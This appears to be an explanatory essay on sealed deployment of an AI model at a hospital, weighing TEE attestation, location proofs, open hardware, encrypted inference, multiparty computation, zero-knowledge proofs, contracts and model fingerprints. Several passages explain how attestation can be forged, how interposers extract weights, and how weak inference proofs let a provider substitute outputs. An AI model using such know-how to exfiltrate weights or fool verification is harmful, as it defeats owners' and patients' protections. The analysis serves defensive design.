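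A recipient with an interposer might find that private key in memory, but could then probably find the weights key there too. A faulty random number generator is a more distinctive danger because it could let the recipient guess the private key without opening the server. The developer can reduce this risk by requiring firmware that fixes known faults and by having the guest image use several sources of randomness.

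### What designers have built

The problem is older than large language models. MLCapsule, which first appeared in 2018, placed a company's model in an isolated environment on the user's own device. The user's data stayed on the device, and the company kept control of the model's parameters. Li and colleagues credit it with showing that one environment can keep both private. Its setting resembles the hospital's because the user owns the machine. Later designs, including Li and colleagues' own, are mostly for clouds, where a separate company runs the hardware.

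Li and colleagues' system protects a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises an existing model. In their test, the base model was the public Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion weights, and an adapter of about 51 megabytes taught it to extract hotel and restaurant bookings from conversations. The adapter was worth protecting because, on a GPU, the model got 62% of 400 conversations exactly right with it, while the base model given three worked examples instead got 14.25%.

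The team started the system five times on real TDX hardware. It passed verification in the three normal starts. In the other two, the team had changed the program or the boot settings, and verification failed before either side released its secret. The altered program still reported its old name, but the verifiers relied on its measurement instead.

Another experiment tested what happens when a program checks a model file's hash and then opens the file again to load it, which gives an intruder time to swap the file. In the team's test with the base model, the swap changed all 180 outputs. When the program instead loaded the same bytes it had checked, all 180 outputs stayed correct. A read-only disk image also prevented the swap. The hospital's sealed model could have this problem if its weights are on storage that hospital staff can change.

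Protected and direct processing gave identical answers in all 400 conversations, and protection made each request take about 0.94% longer. Both versions ran inside the TEE, so this figure excludes any slowdown from the TEE itself. Each attestation exchange was about 94,000 bytes, so a 2,000-byte patient record would be easy to overlook beside it.

The experiments also show that a strict policy can be hard to follow. The cloud platform reported that its firmware was out of date, and the strict policy rejected it all six times. The team then used a policy that accepted outdated firmware. A developer that did the same at the hospital might be accepting a machine with known flaws.

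This is good evidence that both sides can verify one service and withhold their secrets when it changes, but weaker evidence for sealed deployment on the hospital's premises. The tests used a small model on a CPU, with no GPU. The team assumed that TDX's isolation works and that both parties trust the software's build process, and left leaks through the processor's shared components out of scope. A hospital with an interposer could attack TDX's isolation directly.

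Splitting the model into a public base and a private adapter might still suit the hospital. A developer could train an adapter for discharge letters and seal only that part. The hospital's experts could then inspect the base model's weights, although the adapter could contain a backdoor. A developer whose main secret is the base model could not use this approach.

OPAQUE, another confidential-computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026, an open standard for stating the conditions under which a recipient may decrypt a model. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes a key release that works much like steps 1 to 4 of the hospital's exchange, and reports that the developer can withdraw access later.

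The standard comes with 91 tests, all of which pass. They check the logic of the reference software using artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program as one ordinary Python process, with invented evidence and a placeholder key. A developer could pass all 91 tests on a laptop without a TEE. The tests help find programming errors, but the developer would need a separate test on the hospital's server.

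OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Those runs are more relevant than the 91 tests, though the seller conducted them, and not on a recipient's premises. The company acknowledges that no one can tell from a valid signature whether an attacker has extracted the signing key.

The standard covers only the developer's half of the exchange. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, says it "protects the model from the customer" and that existing products protect the customer from the model. He overstates the protection those products give if the hospital cannot examine the runtime. A hospital that accepted the standard would still need to make its own check at step 6 and control the network.

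### Losses that cannot be undone

The two sides also differ in what they lose when the arrangement fails. A thief needs to copy the weights only once, and revoking the hospital's server afterwards does not undo the copying. The theft also affects the developer's business with every other customer that received the same weights.

The hospital loses its data one record at a time. Suppose it produces 200 discharge letters a day and discovers a leak after 30 days. If the runtime had free access to the internet, 6,000 records could have leaked. If its only outlet was the 32-byte random value in an hourly renewal message, the leak would be about 11 full records. The hospital can then limit the damage by sending no more data, while the developer has no equally effective option.

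However, the hospital cannot recover records that have already left. Stolen weights lose some of their commercial value as better models appear, but a leaked psychiatric diagnosis or HIV test result can harm a patient decades later. The patient also had no part in exchanging attestations and could not refuse at step 6.

These differences affect how each side should begin. The hospital can start with invented records, watch the network for a few weeks, and then move to real records from one ward before adding the others. The developer cannot release the weights gradually, because the first successful launch puts the whole model on the hospital's machine. But it can start with an older model or a sealed adapter, and hold back its most valuable weights until it has better evidence about the hardware or the hospital.

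## Can dependence on one vendor's word be reduced?

A second vendor might provide better evidence about the hardware. The hospital's key broker already checks two signatures, one from a chip that AMD certified and one from a chip that NVIDIA certified. The second signature lowers the risk only if an attacker has to break both.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each vendor's root of trust has a 5% chance of failing during the contract, and that the two fail independently. If breaking either one is enough to get the weights, the risk is:

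1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 9.75%

If the attacker has to break both, it is:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

A second vendor therefore nearly doubles the risk in one design and divides it by twenty in the other.

Today's combination of CPU and GPU attestation behaves like the riskier design, in which breaking either chip's attestation is enough, even though the broker demands two valid signatures. Chuang and colleagues broke only the CPU's evidence and borrowed the GPU's from another machine. The reverse should also work, because a recipient with a stolen GPU key could plug in a device that impersonates a GPU, and the uncompromised confidential virtual machine would send it the weights. The memory-bus attacks did not yield such a key, but the developer still carries both risks because each chip handles the weights in readable form.

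To get the lower figure, the developer would have to keep either chip from seeing a whole weight. It could split each weight w into a random number a and a remainder b:

w = a + b

An Intel server would hold every a and an AMD server every b, so an attacker who compromised one server would find only random numbers. The two servers would have to compute the answer jointly, which is slow.

The 0.25% figure also depends on the two vendors failing for unrelated reasons. Intel and AMD both encrypt server memory deterministically, so one type of interposer works against both. If a shared flaw like this accounted for four percentage points of each vendor's 5% chance of failing, the chance of both failing would be about 4% instead of 0.25%. A hospital that owns both servers and is willing to open them could defeat the second vendor's protection for little more than the price of a second interposer.

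### Evidence about who holds the machine

Since interposers require physical access, some researchers want attestation to show where a machine is or who owns it. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose combining the CPU's attestation with evidence from a trusted platform module (TPM), a descendant of the security chip that Schoen wrote about. The cloud company certifies the TPMs in its own data centres. On a dedicated server, the protocol works as follows:

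1. When the server starts, the TPM records hashes of the firmware, the host operating system and the hypervisor.
2. A program on the host creates a signing key that works only while those hashes match an approved state.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the matching public key into its own Intel attestation.
4. The verifier sends a random challenge and receives both pieces of evidence. It checks that they answer the challenge, that the key named in one signed the other, that their measurements agree, and that the cloud company certified the TPM.

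The third step prevents an attacker from running the virtual machine at home while forwarding TPM requests to a server in a real data centre. The hashes alone would not prevent this, because two servers with the same software produce the same hashes.

Rezabek and colleagues assume that Intel's keys are sound and that the cloud company neither tampers with its machines nor certifies TPMs elsewhere. In their tests, evidence took about 0.3 seconds from a virtual TPM and 0.55 seconds from a physical one. They put the total at roughly 0.6 seconds, including the Intel attestation and the comparison. On their own server, the Intel attestation alone took 1.1 seconds, so the total would be closer to two seconds. Either delay is negligible at launch. A bigger obstacle for the hospital is that the prototype needs Intel TDX, because AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the registers that record software loaded after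 launch.

TEE Anchor, Sakurai's September 2026 proposal that organisations certify their own machines, works with AMD and needs no TPM. The organisation reads each processor's unique identifier from its attestation or the vendor's certificate, and signs a certificate containing it. The verifier then checks the attestation as usual and compares its identifier with the one in the organisation's certificate. This added about 5.2 milliseconds on Intel TDX, and the AMD check took less than 10 milliseconds in total. The proposal requires the organisation to guard its machines and to have bought them from an honest supply chain.

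The vendors have narrower versions of the same idea. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign a statement that particular Intel machines belong to it, and AMD can issue a cloud company signing keys that identify the company. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a public register of processors and their locations. Its members may check a machine in person or attach radio beacons that reveal tampering, and a majority must approve each entry.

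Rezabek and colleagues object that a certificate of ownership does not show what the owner's staff have installed, so a dishonest insider could run a modified hypervisor on a properly certified machine. Their own protocol would detect the change on a dedicated server, but it adds more parts that can fail. Sakurai counts the TPM among those parts because researchers have attacked TPMs without physical access.

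Neither protocol gives the developer much protection if the hospital signs the certificate. Rezabek and colleagues trust a cloud company because it would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain from physical attacks on its own customers. That argument does not apply to the hospital, which has a direct use for the weights. The host measurements would still help somewhat, because a developer that could check the hypervisor would be safer from an intruder who had taken over the hospital's administrator accounts to run an attack like SKYFALL, which needs no interposer.

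The certificate would be more trustworthy if it came from somebody with no stake in the weights. The hospital could rent space in a commercial data centre whose operator certifies the machine. That would restore the three-way separation of a public cloud, but most of the drawbacks would fall on the hospital. The records would leave the building, and the hospital could no longer unplug the server itself. Interposers would also become a threat to its patients as well as to the developer, because an outside operator would have access to the memory modules.

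A locked room inside the hospital might suit both sides better. Opening it would take two keys, one held by the hospital and the other by the developer or a local security firm it appoints. Rezabek and colleagues suggest in passing that a trusted certifier could vouch for on-premises hardware using tamper-evident enclosures and records of intrusion, and compare this to Apple's checks on its own AI servers, but they did not build or test it. Two custodians are at least more independent than two processors, since a flaw in AMD's memory encryption doesn't affect whether a security guard is honest. But when a memory module fails at night, both keyholders have to come. The hospital also owns the building and could break through a wall, so the room needs an alarm that erases the cryptographic keys within seconds, and the two sides would have to agree on who pays when it goes off by mistake.

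### Hardware that outsiders can inspect

A vendor could also publish its design, so that others don't have to take its word for how the chip works. OpenTitan, which Google and the non-profit lowRISC launched in 2019, publishes the design of a complete security chip, including its circuits, firmware and tests. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched in 2022, is a published design for a smaller block that is built into a larger processor. It holds the processor's identity key and measures the first firmware that runs, which is where attestation begins.

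With such a design, an outsider can check how the chip derives its keys, which code it accepts and what a measurement covers. That would be a real improvement on the closed firmware that Gu and colleagues had to investigate from outside. But an open block reveals little about the rest of the chip. In a processor with Caliptra, the chip maker still supplies the memory encryption and the controller for the fuses that hold the root secret. The error that exposed EPYC Milan's root secret concerned access to fuses, so a similar error could occur just outside the published part. Publication would not stop interposers either, because the memory encryption is still weak even though researchers already understand it.

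Several steps separate the published design from the chip in the hospital's server. The vendor may modify the design before using it. Commercial software then turns the code into a physical layout, a factory makes the chip from that layout, and somebody writes secrets into its fuses. The hospital can check software by compiling the source itself and comparing hashes, but nobody can hash a chip. A laboratory can grind a chip down and photograph its layers, but this destroys the chip, and the results apply only to that one. Some changes, such as a different chemical treatment of a few transistors, may not show in photographs of the wiring.

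The secret in the chip's fuses is a separate problem, because even a flawless chip can't be trusted if the factory kept a copy. Caliptra lets a later owner add its own randomness, which the chip uses to derive another key that the factory can't calculate. The developer could receive the server first, add the randomness, record the new public key and then send the server to the hospital. The developer would then depend less on the factory's discretion, but would still depend on the chip to protect the new secret.

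### Encrypting the records or the weights

Cryptography can protect a calculation without relying on hardware attestation. The hospital would still need an ordinary computer it trusts, but it wouldn't have to prove anything about that computer to the developer.

With homomorphic encryption, the hospital encrypts a record and sends it to the developer's server. The server computes on the encrypted record and returns an encrypted letter that only the hospital can decrypt. This works like a remote API, except that the developer cannot read the input, and it would make sealed deployment unnecessary.

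But the encryption scheme used for language models supports little beyond addition, multiplication and moving numbers around, so other steps have to be approximated with long polynomials. Each multiplication also uses up some of the ciphertext's capacity for further calculation, and restoring that capacity is slow. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) needed 366.4 seconds on one NVIDIA H100 GPU to process 128 tokens, about a hundred words, with a model of 8 billion weights. Two months later, in *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported 94.5 seconds for the same model, input length and type of GPU, using different algorithms. They needed 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, the same number and type as in the hospital's server.

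That is fast progress, but these times cover only reading the input, not generating output. Without encryption, an H100 can read 16 gigabytes of weights from its memory in about 5 milliseconds, so encrypted processing is probably still about ten thousand times slower. A typical patient record is also several times longer than 128 tokens, and the model the hospital wants is far larger.

This arrangement meets the hospital's concern. The developer keeps its weights on its own servers, as with any API, but Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public and don't claim that the results reveal nothing about them. In their design, the client performs the model's first step, looking up a list of numbers for each token, so the hospital would need that part of the weights.

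*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) describes the reverse arrangement. The developer encrypts the weights, the hospital runs the encrypted model on its own machine, and only the developer can decrypt the answers. This addresses the developer's concern, but it would let the developer read every discharge letter. The hospital could hide a letter by adding a random number to the encrypted answer and subtracting it after decryption. But it could also disguise an encrypted weight the same way, and the developer would unknowingly decrypt it. Cheng and colleagues estimated that the method slows the model by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 and considered it infeasible for full-scale language models.

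### Computing together, or proving the result

Multiparty computation can protect both the developer's weights and the hospital's record. The two parties split the weights and the record into random-looking shares, as in w = a + b, and each calculates on its own shares. An interposer in the hospital's server would then see only random numbers. Neither party has a reason to collude with the other, because that would reveal its own secret.

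The two sides can add their shares separately but must exchange messages to multiply them, and a language model multiplies constantly. PUMA, the first such system tested on a model with 7 billion weights, took about five minutes per token, according to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to secure models offered as services. At that rate, a 300-token discharge letter would take about 25 hours. PUMA also needs three parties who all follow the protocol. Newer systems run on GPUs, but *FuseFSS* (2026), a design for two servers, still assumes that both follow the protocol. The hospital would also need a permanent connection to the developer, so it could not disconnect the server.

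Zero-knowledge proofs address a different risk, that the wrong model wrote the letter. The prover first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights that it cannot change later. It then proves, without revealing the weights, that they produced the letter from the record. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how this can work for matrix multiplication, which consists of very long sums. In each round, the verifier sends a random challenge, and the prover's reply halves the number of terms left to check. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds, and a false claim will almost certainly fail one of them.

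Whoever makes the proof must be able to read both the weights and the patient's record, so either the developer sees the record or the hospital sees the weights. A proof therefore replaces the part of attestation that identifies the model, but not the protected memory. It also doesn't show that the weights are free of backdoors.

The commitment is essential. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that some proofs show only that there are private weights that produce the answer, so a dishonest provider can invent trivial ones that do. Proofs that need less computation can have other gaps. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) commits to the real weights and checks random samples of the calculation, but with the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. In a discharge letter, one changed dose could be dangerous. The scheme in *Towards Verifiable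 AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388.3 seconds to prove one with a 7-billion-weight model. But the faster scheme's proofs include some of the model's weights, which a developer of sealed models would be unlikely to accept.

Even so, proving has become much faster. *Sable* (2026) calculates that FlashProve, Anthropic's system, needs 0.56 trillionths of a second per token for each weight the model uses. If that rate held for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, proving a record and letter totaling 800 tokens would take about 45 seconds on one H100. The hospital could wait that long for a letter it wanted to double-check.

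### What a TEE costs by comparison

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models on the same server with confidential computing on and off. On B200 GPUs with Intel TDX, turning it on reduced inference throughput by 1 to 3% when inference was well configured and by 30 to 40% with standard software settings.

Most of that gap comes from how the CPU sends work to the GPU. Each instruction to start a calculation took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, because protected instructions have to travel through an encrypted channel. In a test that imitated a language model, one step used about 181 such instructions. Sending them separately made the protected version 2.41 times slower. When the software recorded the whole step once and replayed it with a single instruction, the slowdown was 4%.

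NVIDIA measured losses of 1.0% to 7.5% on the newer B300, with the worst at 128 simultaneous requests. Both sets of figures come from companies with a likely interest in the technology, but they roughly agree. Neither test used the hospital's GPUs, which exchange data over the server's ordinary PCIe connections instead of NVIDIA's faster NVLink. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted traffic between CPU and GPU at about 10 gigabytes per second, on a connection capable of about 63. A large model spread over all eight of the hospital's GPUs might therefore lose more than was measured in these tests.

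The table sets the methods side by side. The costs come from different models and machines, so only the large differences mean much.

| Method | Are the weights safe from the hospital? | Are the records safe from the developer? | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE | Yes, unless the hospital attacks the hardware | Yes, if the runtime and network are safe | 1–3% less throughput on B200 (Asad and Grunseid), 1.0–7.5% on B300 (NVIDIA) |
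| Homomorphic encryption of the records | They stay with the developer, apart from any part the hospital needs | Yes | 21.6 seconds to read 128 tokens, 8 billion weights, eight GPUs (You and colleagues) |
| Homomorphic encryption of the weights | Yes, if the developer decrypts only genuine answers | No | 1,000 to 100,000 times slower (Cheng and colleagues) |
| Multiparty computation | Yes | Yes | About 5 minutes per token, 7 billion weights (*From Models to Services*) |
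| Zero-knowledge proof | No, if the hospital makes the proof | No, if the developer makes the proof | About 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, 0.1 to 31 billion weights (Xia and colleagues) |

The fastest figure in the last row comes from a vendor's blog post that was not peer reviewed. In 2026, a TEE is the only one of these methods that is both private and fast enough for the hospital's discharge letters. A proof could be added to identify the model without relying on the chip maker's key.

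### Contracts, audits and liability

A contract can cover some of what the technology can't enforce. The developer could forbid the hospital from opening the server without notice, reserve the right to inspect it unannounced, and set a penalty for copying the weights. In return, the hospital could require an audit of the runtime, a ban on sending out patient data, and compensation if the developer breaks that ban.

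A penalty deters a calculating thief only if:

chance of detection × penalty > value of the theft

Suppose a stolen model is worth €50 million to a thief and the developer has a one-in-five chance of detecting the theft. A penalty would have to exceed €250 million to deter the thief, and few hospitals could pay that. The developer can do more by raising the chance of detection. An inspector who opens the server may find an interposer, but attacks such as Battering RAM leave no trace once the device is removed.

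Recognising a stolen copy of a model may be easier than detecting the theft. Cheng and colleagues train a model to give secret responses to secret questions, which they call fingerprints. They could add about a thousand to a model with 7 billion weights with almost no effect on its accuracy, and at least half typically survived further training. If half survive in a stolen copy, the chance that none of ten secret questions gets its secret response is about one in a thousand. A developer that gave each customer different fingerprints could tell which customer's copy had leaked. But it would first have to find the copy and be able to question it, which it could not do if the thief used the model only in private.

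The hospital may not like fingerprints either. Like a backdoor, a fingerprint is a hidden response to a hidden trigger, and the hospital can't check that every fingerprint is harmless. Giving each hospital its own fingerprint would also make the weights slightly different, so hospitals could no longer compare hashes to confirm that they had received the same model.

Attestation can provide evidence in court even after it has failed to protect the weights. An attestation forged with a stolen key still identifies the processor the key came from. If the broker received two simultaneous requests that both appeared to come from the hospital's chip, the developer would have evidence that somebody had copied the chip's key, though not of who did it. A technician who sells the weights is unlikely to worry about the hospital's liability, but that liability gives the hospital a reason to supervise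 anyone who can enter the server room.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company that processes patient data on a hospital's behalf to allow audits, and it lets patients claim compensation for harm. A developer might argue that it doesn't process the data, because its software runs on the hospital's machine and should send nothing back. The hospital should therefore write audit rights into the contract rather than wait for a court to decide whether the regulation applies to the developer.

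Neither side has much leverage over the hardware vendor. Intel and AMD state publicly that their processors do not resist interposers, so a customer has little basis for claiming that a successful interposer attack is a defect. A contract with the vendor also cannot override a government order to stop certifying chips.

Money can replace some of the developer's lost sales and compensate patients for a leak. A court can also order the hospital to delete its copy of the weights, but the order does not bind a stranger abroad who has already downloaded them.
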